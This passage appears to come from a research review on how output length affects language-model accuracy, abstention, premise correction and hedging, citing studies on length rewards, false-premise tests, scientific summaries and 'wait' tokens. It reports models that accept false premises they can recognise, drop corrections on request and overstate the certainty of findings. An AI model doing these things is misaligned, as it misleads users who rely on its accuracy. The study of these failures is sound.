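where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, L is the length of the reasoning, and L_max is the maximum length. In the smallest model, this shortened replies at every level of difficulty. Accuracy improved on questions that the model had previously solved between 25% and 50% of the time, and barely moved on the easiest and hardest. But the reward also favours correct answers, so the improvement may have come from ordinary practice and not from writing less.

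Under the length penalty, the 4-billion-parameter model's replies became shorter at first and then started to lengthen again, mostly because its wrong answers grew longer. He et al. suspect that continued pressure to be brief had damaged the model's ability to complete a solution. When they rewarded length instead, replies got longer, but later in training the extra text seemed to be mostly repetition.

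They then tried a reward set separately for each question. It compares the shorter half of the model's sampled answers with the longer half and favours whichever length was more often correct. With this reward, the 4-billion-parameter model used up to 37% fewer tokens than before training. On one competition benchmark, accuracy was up to 4 points higher than after the same training without a length term.

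### When the correct answer is that nobody can tell

In all these tests a model gains nothing by declining to answer, but Bogdan (2026), in *Free Energy Heuristics*, included questions on which declining was correct. He gave seven models 45 questions, each with five different instructions about how much to reason, and repeated every combination five times. Thirty-one questions had no determinable answer, including forecasts of one-off events, questions about invented objects, and strategic dilemmas. Each of these offered "cannot be determined" as a choice. The other 14 were controls, made up of simple multiplications and probability questions.

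| Instruction | Correctly chose "cannot be determined" |
|---|---|
| Answer in one line | 77.1% |
| Three steps or fewer | 66.5% |
| About seven steps | 64.7% |
| About fifteen steps | 64.4% |
| No limit on steps | 62.1% |

Accuracy on the controls stayed at about 82% to 84% on average, so the models abstained less when they reasoned more. The dropped-caveat explanation predicts the reverse, but the experiment does not refute it. "Cannot be determined" was one of the listed answers and took no more space than the others, so a request for a short reply could not have left the models without room for it. Such a request might still make a model omit a correction that it has to write itself.

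Bogdan argues that when a model cannot assess how reliable its evidence is, each further step pushes it towards a specific but unfounded answer. In a small pilot, Mistral 7B was given a question about five firms and an unpredictable regulator. It always abstained when asked to answer directly and never abstained when told to reason. The opposite happened with a question about made-up terms, where the model abstained only when asked for about seven steps or more.

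More than two-thirds of the decline in accuracy came between the instruction to use at most three steps and the one-line answer. Whether the model reasons at all seems to matter more than how much it reasons. The final row is not necessarily the longest condition, since in the pilot Mistral wrote fewer steps with no limit than when asked for fifteen.

"Cannot be determined" was the correct answer to all 31 of these questions, so a model that readily chooses it would score well without recognizing anything about the questions. The controls asked for numbers, so they could not reveal this habit. The steady control scores also do not show that working is useless for arithmetic, because the multiplications used only one- and two-digit numbers.

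The effect also differed across models. Reasoning clearly reduced abstention in three Qwen2.5 models. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the same tendency, but their results were too weak to be conclusive on their own. Mistral showed no clear effect, and Phi-3.5, the smallest model, abstained more when it reasoned. The effect passed the main test, which Bogdan had fixed in advance. But in a planned check that allowed the effect of length to vary from question to question, the probability that reasoning reduced abstention was 93.5%, just short of his 95% threshold.

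### Hakim's 115 problems

Hakim reports the most striking evidence that less working can improve accuracy. He gave four large models and three small ones the 115 problems on which small models had beaten large ones, using three prompts. The control prompt was usually just the question. The brief prompt asked for at most 50 words on mathematics problems, or a letter and one sentence on multiple-choice questions. The third asked for the answer alone. He relied on the models to follow these instructions and did not cut replies off to shorten them.

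| Prompt | Median length, large models | Accuracy, large models | Accuracy, small models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 197 tokens | 40.2% | 84.4% |
| Brief | 78 tokens | 66.5% | 81.3% |
| Answer only | 57 tokens | 61.7% | 69.5% |

The selection of problems alone could produce part of the 26.3-point gain. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, and for each one, 80% of reasonable wordings would lead it to the right answer. With one particular wording, it fails about 200. If we ask only those 200 again with a different wording, it will get about 160 right. Its accuracy on those questions rises from 0% to 80%, even if the new wording is just as long.

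Hakim's selection was less extreme because he averaged over eleven large models. Averaging partly cancels out chance failures by single models, but it would not cancel out failures that a particular prompt causes in many of them. He also had each model always pick its most probable next token, so repeating a question with the same prompt should produce much the same reply. The control condition therefore preserves the failures that led to a problem's selection, while a new prompt may avoid them.

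By the same reasoning, the small models should do worse under a new prompt, because he had selected problems on which they did well. They did lose 3.1 points with the brief prompt, but that is a small drop for a selection effect. This may be because the brief prompt shortened their replies by only about 15%, compared with 60% for the large models, so their answers had less opportunity to change.

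Besides asking for a shorter reply, the brief prompt asked for a letter on multiple-choice questions, and the control prompt did not. A program marked a reply wrong if it could not find a letter in it. A large model that described the correct option in a sentence could therefore fail under the control prompt and pass under the brief one, even if it had worked out the same answer both times. On elementary science questions, the small models outscored the large ones by 71.4 points under the control prompt, which looks more like a marking problem than ignorance on the part of the large models.

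Hakim checked 200 random replies by hand and found that the program had read 98.5% of them correctly. An error rate of 1.5% across all 46,035 replies would mean roughly 690 misread ones. Selecting the 115 problems that large models failed would tend to concentrate those errors in that set. The eleven large models gave only 1,265 replies to those problems, so a few hundred misread ones would be enough to distort the result.

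On the 34 reading comprehension problems, the control prompt already told the models to answer only "Yes" or "No". The small models' lead there rose slightly under the brief prompt, from 23.5 points to 24.3. Hakim suggests that models need to elaborate when they combine several sentences of a passage, but we would expect the same result if much of the improvement elsewhere came from specifying the format. The cases in which large models overtook small ones came from just 13 mathematics problems and 11 science problems. Hakim calls his estimate of how far brevity closes the gap an upper bound, because he chose large models that were especially prone to elaborate.

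The comparison between the brief and answer-only prompts avoids most of these problems, because both prompts were new to the models and specified the form of the answer. When they could show brief working, the large models scored 4.8 points higher and the small ones 11.8 points higher. The large models still wrote a median of 57 tokens under the answer-only prompt, so a strict ban on working might have lowered their accuracy further. These results support the explanation that shortening the output removes computation, even though Hakim's headline result seems to contradict it.

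### Models trained to be concise

Another way to get short answers is to train a model on them. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (DatologyAI team, 2026) compared pairs of vision-language models, which answer questions about images. The two models in each pair had the same architecture and training procedure, but one learned from a public dataset and the other from a version that DatologyAI had curated to contain concise, correct examples.

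| Size | Tokens per reply, original data | Tokens per reply, curated data | Accuracy, original data | Accuracy, curated data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 57.3 | 32.4 | 50.5% | 63.8% |
| 2 billion | 55.8 | 42.1 | 54.1% | 66.0% |
| 4 billion | 59.6 | 32.5 | 54.9% | 69.1% |

The curated models wrote less and were right more often. That could be misleading if they had become shorter by refusing more questions, since refusals tend to be brief. To check, the DatologyAI team split the difference in average length into three parts. Let p be the share of questions a model refuses, R the average length of its refusals and A the average length of its other replies, with subscript a for the curated model and b for the one it is compared with. Then

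$$\bar n_a - \bar n_b = (p_a - p_b)(R_b - A_b) + p_a(R_a - R_b) + (1 - p_a)(A_a - A_b).$$

The first term is the effect of refusing more or less often, the second is the effect of shorter refusals, and the third is the effect of shorter answers. In seven comparisons, including four with outside models, the third term accounted for 98% to 100% of the difference, and the first for at most 1.8%. The curated 4-billion-parameter model refused no questions in the standard tests and its counterpart refused only 0.19%, so there were hardly any refusals to add or remove.

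On a separate set of 1,129 prompts, some designed to provoke refusals, shorter answers still accounted for about 75% of the difference between the curated and original models. Almost all the rest came from shorter refusals.

This rules out a change in refusals, but not the loss of smaller caveats. A search for typical phrases flagged about 13,500 replies as refusals, but a language model judged only about 5% of them genuine. The others were real answers with wording such as "the text is not legible from this angle". If the curated models used fewer of these hedges, the saving would appear in the third term, together with any saving from less working or padding.

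Length explains practically none of the curated models' advantage in accuracy in the DatologyAI study. The advantage was 17.1 points overall and 17.6 points when the team compared replies of equal length on the same benchmarks. The likelier cause is better training data. Training can teach a model to reach in one or a few passes an answer that it would otherwise have to work out in writing, so accuracy at a given length can change with training.

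Most of these benchmarks also require little working. The median reply from the curated 4-billion-parameter model was three tokens long. In mathematics, the 2-billion-parameter version trailed Qwen3.5-2B, a model that writes out its reasoning, by 17.1 points. At 4 billion parameters, the reasoning model's overall accuracy was about one point higher, and it led by more than two points in only one of eight categories, reading text in documents. Its replies averaged 1,284 tokens. The models come from different developers, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of reasoning.

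Shorter text can also contain fewer mistakes because it makes fewer claims, as happened with image captions. At 2 billion parameters, the curated model's captions were 59% shorter and mentioned 19% fewer things that were not in the image. By the team's figures, false mentions per character roughly doubled, so each claim was no more reliable.

### Which curve fits which explanation

If text carries computation, accuracy should stay level while a model cuts repetition and then fall once it starts to cut steps. The drop should begin at a greater length for problems with more dependent steps. GPT-4o's results fit this pattern, as do the heavy losses in the speed round of the mathematics competition and a further experiment by Tomlinson and colleagues. They had GPT-5.2 find the largest number in a list or check whether two strings of bits were equal, which a transformer can largely do in parallel.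 The length of its reasoning levelled off as the inputs grew, while its accuracy stayed nearly perfect. On their three harder problems, its reasoning had kept getting longer.

Dropping caveats should not change accuracy when the grader only checks answers against a key, so it cannot explain the 20 points that Qwen2.5-7B lost between 400 and 100 tokens. Formatting and truncation may explain some of that loss. If the grader also rewards corrections or abstentions, dropping caveats should lower scores even on questions that need only one step.

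Neither lost computation nor lost caveats would explain accuracy that rises as replies get shorter. Selection and marking could produce much of the rise in Hakim's data. In He and colleagues' experiments, a very long reply may result from a failed attempt, in which case cutting it short would save tokens without correcting the answer.

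## Do short factual answers fail because the caveat is missing?

Unlike the mathematics tests, some tests of factual knowledge give credit for correcting a question or declining to answer it. These tests provide the strongest support for the dropped-caveat explanation. If a request for brevity makes a model stop declining, its error rate can rise sharply without any loss of factual knowledge.

### How abstention changes an error rate

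OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last two rows of the table show the results scored under two marking rules.

| Per 100 questions | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22 | 24 |
| Wrong | 26 | 75 |
| No specific answer | 52 | 1 |
| Score with 1 for right, 0 otherwise | 22 | 24 |
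| Score with 1 for right, −1 for wrong, 0 for no answer | −4 | −51 |

o4-mini scores slightly higher under the first rule and far lower under the second. A much smaller penalty would also reverse the order. If each wrong answer loses p points, gpt-5-thinking-mini scores 22 − 26p and o4-mini scores 24 − 75p, so gpt-5-thinking-mini leads once p exceeds 2/49, or about 0.04.

The two models could have the same knowledge and still get these scores. If we replaced 49 of o4-mini's wrong answers and two of its right ones with "I don't know", it would have 22 right answers, 26 wrong answers and 52 abstentions, exactly the other model's record. Reversing the change would add two right answers and nearly triple the errors. Because these are different models, their knowledge may well differ too, but the scores alone do not show it.

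To abstain this selectively, a model must be able to tell, at least roughly, which of its answers are doubtful. If o4-mini withdrew 51 answers at random, it would keep only about 12 of its 24 correct ones. OpenAI argues that judging confidence takes much less computation than answering correctly. For example, a small model that can't read Māori can easily decline a question in Māori. If OpenAI is right, a model should still be able to identify questions it can't answer when its output must be short.

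Whether to guess depends on the marking rule. A model that is right with probability c expects to gain

$$c - p(1-c)$$

points by answering, compared with zero for abstaining. Guessing therefore pays when c is greater than p/(1 + p). With no penalty, any guess is worth making, even a guess at a stranger's birthday with a 1 in 365 chance of success. With a penalty of one point, the model should answer only if it is more than 50% confident, and with three points, more than 75%. OpenAI blames accuracy-only benchmarks for encouraging developers to build models that guess, and wants the main benchmarks to penalize confident errors more than abstentions.

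None of this shows that brevity reduces abstention, because OpenAI did not vary the length of the answers. "I don't know" is already a short answer, and the models Bogdan tested abstained more often when he asked for one-line answers. To support the dropped-caveat explanation, an experiment would have to show that asking for brevity makes models accept claims they would otherwise have rejected.

### Satirical questions and concise prompts

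*Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025) reports such an experiment. The researchers, who work at the AI testing company Giskard, collected ironic forum posts and articles from satirical websites such as The Onion and Le Gorafi. They had a language model turn these into questions in English, French and Spanish, which people then reviewed. One question was which country plans to send elite units to secure French institutions if the Rassemblement National wins the elections. A model that accepted the false premise described a confidential agreement between Emmanuel Macron and Giorgia Meloni to deploy Italian Carabinieri.

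Seventeen models, none of them reasoning models, answered 876 prompts of this kind. In 430 prompts, the question came alone or after a neutral system prompt (a developer's instruction placed before the user's message). The other 446 included an instruction to give an answer that was concise, brief, short or "in a few words". GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged every reply by majority vote.

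With the concise instructions, 11 of the 17 models were significantly worse at resisting misinformation, by up to 20 points: all three Claude models, both Mistral models, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o, Grok 2, Llama 3.1 405B, Llama 4 Maverick and the later DeepSeek V3. The other six were GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 Max and the earlier DeepSeek V3. With about 440 replies per condition, the test could easily miss a true drop of five points, so some of these six may also have become slightly worse.

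Press accounts disagree about which models brevity affected. The Decoder's *Confident user prompts make LLMs more likely to hallucinate* describes Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as largely stable, and reports significant drops for GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek V3. The paper's significance tests contradict the article on GPT-4o mini and all three models it describes as stable. They also contradict it on DeepSeek V3, unless the article means the later version. Other coverage reports that Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 84% with neutral prompts and 64% with concise ones, which matches the largest drop in the paper. The Decoder may have confused high scores with stability, since Gemini 1.5 Pro and the Claude models led the benchmark's overall ranking.

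Language models that act as judges tend to prefer longer answers, which alone could produce a drop like this. Le Jeune and colleagues reviewed 50 verdicts from each condition by hand and found three errors in each set. That makes a large bias unlikely, but 50 verdicts are too few to exclude a bias of several points. They also varied the system prompt for ordinary factual questions drawn from Wikipedia and the news, but report the effect of brevity only for the satirical ones. The ordinary questions would have been a useful control, because if brevity mainly removes corrections, it should do little harm when a question contains nothing to correct.

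### Does a rebuttal need room?

Giskard's interpretation is that short answers leave no space for a rebuttal. Dora (2025) argues in *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers* that a good rebuttal has to acknowledge the false premise, explain the error and supply accurate information. A model that must be brief can either invent a short answer or reject the question and seem unhelpful. In Giskard's data, models tended to invent an answer.

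The Phare judges did not require an explanation. When a question rested on an invented event, a reply could pass by saying only that the model was not aware of the event. "No such plan exists" would pass, so even a limit of "a few words" left enough room. Other questions were sensible but came with a joke answer, such as yoga as the second leading cause of death in the United States. For these, any other answer passed, even a wrong one, so no caveat was needed. The paper does not report separate results for the two types of question.

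A lack of space therefore cannot literally cause the failures. Dora may still be right that models avoid a bare denial because it seems unhelpful. In that case, the request for brevity changes which answer the model chooses, and the caveat is missing because of that choice.

Another explanation is lost computation. A model with room to write might begin with background on election security in France, including which ministry and police forces are responsible. That text becomes part of its input and may make it more likely to answer that foreign troops have no role. A model limited to a few words must produce "Italy" or a denial almost at once. The extra room can only help if the background comes before the answer, which Poddar and colleagues found to be uncommon in everyday replies, though models may respond differently to odd questions.

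Phare's design cannot separate these readings. An instruction to be concise shortens the text both before and after the answer, and the judges recorded only whether the reply passed. The paper does not report how long the replies were or where the rebuttals appeared in them. Le Jeune and colleagues' explanation is that brevity can suppress the "nuance or justification needed to correctly reject false content", which is compatible with both readings.

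A better test would ask the model in a separate conversation whether the premise is true and limit the reply to one word. If the model answers no there but accepts the same premise in a short answer, it did not need to write out any background to tell that the premise was false. Another test would restore hidden reasoning while keeping the answer short. The first Phare study did not do this, but a later version, described in Hugging Face's *Phare LLM benchmark V2*, includes reasoning models.

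A second experiment by Le Jeune and colleagues shows that corrections can disappear even when the user doesn't ask for brevity. They presented false or controversial claims in an unsure tone ("Could it be true that...") or a confident one ("I firmly believe that..."). The confident tone made 10 of the 17 models significantly worse at debunking the claims, by up to 15 points. The three Claude models were all sensitive to brevity but showed no significant effect of tone, while GPT-4o mini, Qwen 2.5 Max, Gemma 3 and the earlier DeepSeek V3 were sensitive to tone but not to brevity. A general tendency to agree with the user would not easily explain both results, although the two experiments used different questions.

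### False premises with limits from 50 to 3,000 words

If rebuttals need more words, a looser word limit should bring them back. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Knowing but Not Correcting* with 300 requests that contain a false premise, such as a request to summarize Einstein's Nobel acceptance speech for his theory of relativity. When the requests stood alone, eight models corrected between 80% and 99% of the false premises. The researchers then added ordinary context, such as "I am writing my graduation thesis", a required format, a word limit or an instruction to leave out extra explanations.

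They report that this context suppressed between 19% and 90% of the corrections, depending on the model. The higher figures are partly due to a strict counting rule, which counted a correction as suppressed if the model failed on just one of up to ten differently worded versions. GPT-5.1 reached 90% by that rule, but in a separate test that combined all the types of context, it accepted 30% of the premises without a hedge.

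Adding only a length limit raised unhedged acceptance by 8.9 points on average across six models. The increase was 21 points for DeepSeek-V3.2 and zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A general request for brevity added 2.2 points, and a mild instruction to keep to the task added 10.1.

Replies that accepted the premise but expressed some doubt also fell with the length limit, from about 3.3% to 1.3% on average. Even if every lost hedge turned into unhedged acceptance, that would account for only about two of the nine points. The other seven must come from replies that would otherwise have corrected the premise or avoided repeating it. So in this experiment the limit mostly removed whole corrections, and seldom removed only the hedge from an otherwise unchanged answer.

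Chen and colleagues next varied the limit for four models. All these prompts also included the mild instruction to keep to the task.

| Stated limit | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.1 | Grok 4.1 Fast | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 14.7% | 11.3% | 14.0% | 29.7% |
| 50 words | 29.3% | 18.3% | 28.0% | 32.7% |
| 200 words | 23.7% | 19.3% | 27.0% | 29.7% |
| 1,000 words | 37.0% | 15.0% | 25.7% | 42.0% |
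| 3,000 words | 39.5% | 11.7% | 19.6% | 42.3% |

On average, the four models accepted 27% of false premises without a hedge when limited to 50 words, 28% when limited to 3,000 and 17% with no limit. A 3,000-word limit leaves enough space for a one-sentence correction and for background before the answer, so a lack of space cannot explain the higher rate at that limit. Mentioning a limit seems to matter more than its size, at least for Gemini and DeepSeek. But GPT-5.1 and Grok accepted fewer false premises as the limit rose, so space may matter for them.

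A model might treat a 3,000-word limit as a target and concentrate on producing a long essay that depends on the premise being true. This would explain why Gemini and DeepSeek did worse with 3,000 words than with 50, but it would also mean that tests at the shortest and longest limits do not measure the same thing.

In another test, Chen and colleagues kept the limit at 50 words and changed only how firmly the prompt discouraged comments. With no such instruction, the four models accepted between 10% and 26% of the premises. When the prompt told them to state the premise as fact without caveats, they accepted between 55% and 97%. Because the word limit was the same, this is good evidence that models can withhold corrections they are able to make. It is also evidence against blaming length, because users who ask for short answers often also ask for no extra comments.

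### Does the model know that the premise is false?

The dropped-caveat explanation assumes that the model has recognized the problem but doesn't mention it. Chen and colleagues looked for signs of this inside Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, using 134 false premises that it corrected when they stood alone but accepted in context. The model's internal representation of the false claim was almost identical in both cases, and the model assigned similarly low probabilities to the claim's words. They conclude that the model detects the error in both cases but, in context, selects a reply that ignores it.

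The measurements do not fully support that conclusion. The claim is worded the same way in both prompts, so we would expect similar representations and probabilities whether or not the model had classified it as false. A comparison with true claims would help show whether the model was responding to falsehood or only to unusual wording, but the paper does not report one.

In their more informative second experiment, they took 30 other pairs of prompts and calculated the average difference between the model's internal state when it corrected a premise and when it complied. They then added this difference to one of the middle layers while the model answered the 134 requests. The model corrected or questioned 58.2% of the premises it had previously accepted. In a trial on 20 requests, adding the calculated difference produced corrections in 50% of cases, compared with 10% for a random change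 of the same size. The prompts and word limits were unchanged, so many of the corrections did not depend on permission to write more.

The intervention may also have made the model more likely to object in general. Chen and colleagues do not report whether it began to dispute true premises, and its accuracy on a general knowledge and reasoning test fell from 77.6% to 61.0%. The behavioural results are therefore stronger evidence. The model corrected these premises when they were presented alone, so it had the relevant knowledge, although its replies could also be longer in that case.

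### Scope limits lost in summaries

A summary is a useful test of lost caveats because the caveats are in the source text, and the model does not have to discover them. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the abstracts and articles they summarized. They looked for three ways in which a conclusion can become broader:

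- The summary drops a restriction to particular people or quantities, so that a result about the participants in a trial becomes a claim about patients in general.
- It changes the past tense to the present, so that "was associated" becomes "is associated".
- It turns a description into a recommendation.

One source reported that weekly dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. It also listed the two doses tested and the patients' other treatments, and reported that the drug had no effect on body mass index. Llama 3.3 70B's output described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease.

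Results differed widely between models. Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a broad conclusion of one of these kinds. With a simple request for a summary, 89 of Llama 3.3 70B's summaries contained one, compared with 65 of ChatGPT-4o's and 31 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. None of the Claude models differed significantly from the original abstracts.

Peters and Chin-Yee did not vary the length of the summaries, so they cannot say how much of the loss came from compression. Their findings suggest that compression is not the whole cause. Expert summaries of 100 of the same medical articles, written for the journal digest *NEJM Journal Watch*, were not significantly more likely than the articles to contain broad conclusions. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. Changing "was" to "is" also removes a limit on the claim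 without saving any words. The models' broader claims often still contained hedges such as "may" or "suggests", so a summary can keep its hedges and still lose its limits of scope.

### Hedges lost without much shortening

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, measured expressions of doubt directly. They had five models paraphrase or rewrite single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports, and asked another model whether the original or the new version sounded more certain. If c is the certainty that a text expresses, x_o the original and x_M the model's version, then

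$$\delta = c(x_M) - c(x_o),$$

and the rate of certainty distortion is the share of sentences for which δ is not zero. For example, a radiology report suggested lung disease as a possible explanation for extra space behind the breastbone. Qwen3 8B's paraphrase gave the disease as the cause.

Between 12.5% and 75.3% of the outputs changed the certainty of the original, depending on the model and the task. Most models raised it 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. The judgments are somewhat subjective, and agreement between individuals was low in a check with 129 people, though the judging model matched the average human view better than a typical person did. Random disagreement could inflate the overall rate, but it would not easily explain why increases outnumber decreases.

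Belem and colleagues did not set different length limits, but they checked whether the models sounded more certain simply because they wrote less. They adjusted statistically for changes in length and also compared outputs of matched length. Length did not fully explain the added certainty. Hedges can disappear from a rewrite that is no shorter than the original, so the request for brevity may not account for every hedge missing from a short answer.

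Belem and colleagues also tested whole documents, including summaries of 500 academic abstracts. Here the models changed the certainty of 15% to 25% of the findings, and they increased it 3 to 11 times as often as they decreased it. That imbalance is larger than for single sentences, as we would expect if summarizing removes more hedges than paraphrasing does. But the documents differed from the sentences, and the researchers had not validated this version of the measurement against human judgments.

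Some of the certainty in short scientific texts comes from the people who write them. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) reports that in some fields, a language model rated a paper's main result as stronger when it read the abstract than when it read the discussion section. The study used one model and one publisher's journals. A model trained on such abstracts might learn to associate short summaries with confident wording, but the study did not test this.

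Asking for accuracy does not reliably restore the caveats. When Peters and Chin-Yee told models not to introduce inaccuracies, the odds of an overly broad conclusion roughly doubled compared with a simple request. Belem and colleagues gave a more specific instruction, to preserve the certainty of the original, along with two general ones about meaning and unsupported content. With these instructions, models changed the certainty of 41.9% of sentences in news rewrites, down from 64.3%, and increases in certainty no longer clearly outnumbered decreases.

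## Do expressions of doubt inside the reasoning do any work?

A phrase such as "wait" or "I am not sure" can change the answer when it appears in a chain of thought, because the model has not yet given its answer. The phrase is then both a caveat and a step in the reasoning, so a model that omits such phrases to save space may also skip the re-check they would have prompted.

An expression of doubt can trigger a correction, start a check that only confirms an answer, or show a reader where the working may be wrong. The evidence for these roles is uneven, partly because most experiments change the words of doubt but not the checks that follow them.

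### How "wait" can start a re-check

"Wait" works by changing which text is likely to come next. It carries no intermediate result, unlike the 408 in the arithmetic example. In an example from *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the model s1-32B counted the letter r in "raspberry" and got two. When the model was about to stop, the program running it blocked the marker that ends the reasoning and added "Wait". The model then re-read the question, spelled the word out again and got three. The computation happened in the second count, but the model would have stopped at two without the added word.

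An expression of doubt can also make a model more likely to revise a step that is correct. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, inserted single words after correct steps written by OLMo-3 7B, an open model. After reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for right answers to practice problems, the model revised the correct step 20.8% of the time after "Wait" and 5.5% after "Next". A language model judged what counted as a revision. A second judge put the gap at only 5.4 points, rather than 15.3, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

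A model can re-check its reasoning without a visible error. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) identifies self-corrections in four reasoning models that begin with an unexplained doubt, such as "wait, maybe", and no stated contradiction. But a "wait" may also be caused by the previous one. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) reports that inserting one "wait" into a small model's reasoning made further ones about 100 times more likely over the next 20 positions.

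### Banning the words

If a model needs expressions of doubt to reason correctly, banning them should lower its accuracy. In *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) made it practically impossible for a model to write any of 17 words, including "wait", "hmm", "maybe", "but", "check" and "again". They tested three reasoning models on AMC 2023, a mathematics competition, and on two years of the harder American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME).

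| Model | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 91.3% → 95.5%, 30% shorter | 73.3% → 71.3%, 16% shorter | 66.7% → 68.0%, 31% shorter |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 90.0% → 96.0%, 28% shorter | 70.0% → 69.3%, 26% shorter | 59.3% → 62.7%, 23% shorter |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.5% → 96.7%, 13% shorter | 81.3% → 83.3%, 16% shorter | 66.7% → 64.4%, 14% shorter |

Accuracy rose in five of the nine cases and never fell by much more than two points, which means little on tests of 30 problems. Some of the gains may have come from the length limit. Any reply that reached 32,768 tokens before finishing counted as wrong, so shorter reasoning would have let more replies finish.

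The ban lowered accuracy in other tests. On EMMA-mini, a test of reasoning about images, Kimi-VL's reasoning became 60% shorter and its accuracy fell from 34.8% to 27.5%. The smaller Qwen3 models, which were distilled (trained to reason by imitating text from a stronger model), lost more than 12 points on AIME 2025. Wang and colleagues suggest that distilled models depend on the wording they learned, while models trained by reinforcement learning do not. That can't be the whole explanation, because the small model in *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* was also distilled, yet a penalty on eight similar words shortened its responses by about 1,000 tokens each with minimal loss of accuracy.

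Other experiments found that suppression does harm. Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information*, estimated at each token how much a model's internal state depended on the correct answer. The estimate jumped at no more than 5% of the tokens, where the model often produced "So", "Hmm", "Wait" or "Therefore". Banning such words on mathematics tests significantly lowered accuracy, while banning the same number of randomly chosen tokens made little difference.

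This is weaker evidence than it appears that expressions of doubt contribute to the reasoning. "So" and "Therefore" express no doubt, and a randomly chosen token may be one the model would hardly ever have written. The internal state that produces "Wait" depends only on the text before it, so a peak in that state means the model already had information about the answer when it wrote the word, not that the word supplied it.

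In *Oops, Wait*, Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026) suppressed the words most typical of wrong solutions. Averaged over two mathematics tests and one science test, accuracy fell from 81.0% to 77.3% for a distilled 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and from 74.7% to 70.1% for QwQ-32B. It rose by one point for s1.1-32B, a model trained on only about 1,000 worked solutions. For QwQ-32B, the suppressed words were "this", "if", "in", "the" and "alternatively", so its accuracy may have fallen because it is hard to write English without "the".

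A model can still check its work when it is banned from writing words that express doubt. In one solution that Wang and colleagues examined, Qwen3-32B normally worked through essentially the same algebra five times. Under the ban, it still discarded a false root and verified its result in the original equations. Some models also learn to solve problems without such words. Kou and colleagues examined 18 training runs that applied reinforcement learning directly to models that hardly ever wrote "wait". Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by a median of 42.9 points, and the word stayed nearly absent in 17 of the runs. One of the resulting models got 91.4% right and wrote "wait" four times in 2.4 million tokens.

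Most models that write the word seem to have picked it up from text containing earlier models' reasoning. The word itself is therefore not necessary for good mathematical reasoning, but banning words cannot show whether re-checking is necessary.

### Adding "wait" to prolong the reasoning

The opposite experiment adds doubt when a model is ready to stop. Muennighoff and colleagues twice blocked s1-32B from ending its reasoning and compared the effects of inserting different words where it would have stopped. The tests included GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions.

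| What the program did | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let the model stop | 50.0% | 93.0% | 57.6% |
| Blocked the ending, added nothing | 50.0% | 90.2% | 55.1% |
| Added "Alternatively" | 50.0% | 92.2% | 59.6% |
| Added "Hmm" | 50.0% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| Added "Wait" | 53.3% | 93.0% | 59.6% |

Adding "Wait" instead of letting the model stop gained one AIME problem, no MATH-500 problems and about four science questions. The second row is a more informative comparison because it adds length without a cue. That lowered two of the three scores, and "Wait" or "Hmm" prevented the loss. So the word seems to influence how the model uses the extra tokens, though these differences are also small. Blocking the ending six times raised the AIME score to 56.7%, where it levelled off, and blocking it too often could send the model into loops.

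Later work found the method unreliable. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) reports that adding "Wait" could raise accuracy, lower it or leave it unchanged. Most answers stayed the same, but on some problems the model alternated between answers. *Budget Internalization* (2026) added the word to the reasoning of a Qwen3.5-4B model trained with a 4,000-token budget. The model used more tokens, but its accuracy still did not rise with length as it had before that training.

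The clearest gain appears in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, by d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026). They gave small Qwen2.5 and Llama models their own first attempt, followed by "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." They report that this reliably improved accuracy when the model had been uncertain, including a gain of 8.41 points on MATH-500. The prompt also asked for step-by-step work and gave the model a second attempt, so the expression of doubt may account for only part of the gain. The models changed strategy on their own in about 6% of more than a million chains, and those chains tended to be less accurate than the rest. A model may change strategy because it is already having trouble, so this doesn't show that the change lowered accuracy.

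### Confirming an answer the model already has

*First Try Matters* (2025) examined eight models' reasoning on mathematics problems and found that more than 90% of re-checks after a first answer left it unchanged. Usually fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer. The models also re-checked more on easier problems than on harder ones, where errors were more likely.

Lorup (2026), in *Concise-9B*, measured how much reasoning comes after the answer has settled. Like Zhai and colleagues, he forced early answers, interrupting Qwen3.5-9B after every 2,048 reasoning tokens. He counted an answer as settled from the first interruption after which every forced answer matched the final one.

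| | Hard problems (1,276) | Mixed problems (2,275) |
|---|---|---|
| Average reasoning length | 16,057 tokens | 10,729 tokens |
| Share after the forced answer settled | 54% | 64% |
| Accuracy with full reasoning | 73.2% | 85.5% |
| Change if stopped after three matching forced answers | −9.2 points | −2.4 points |
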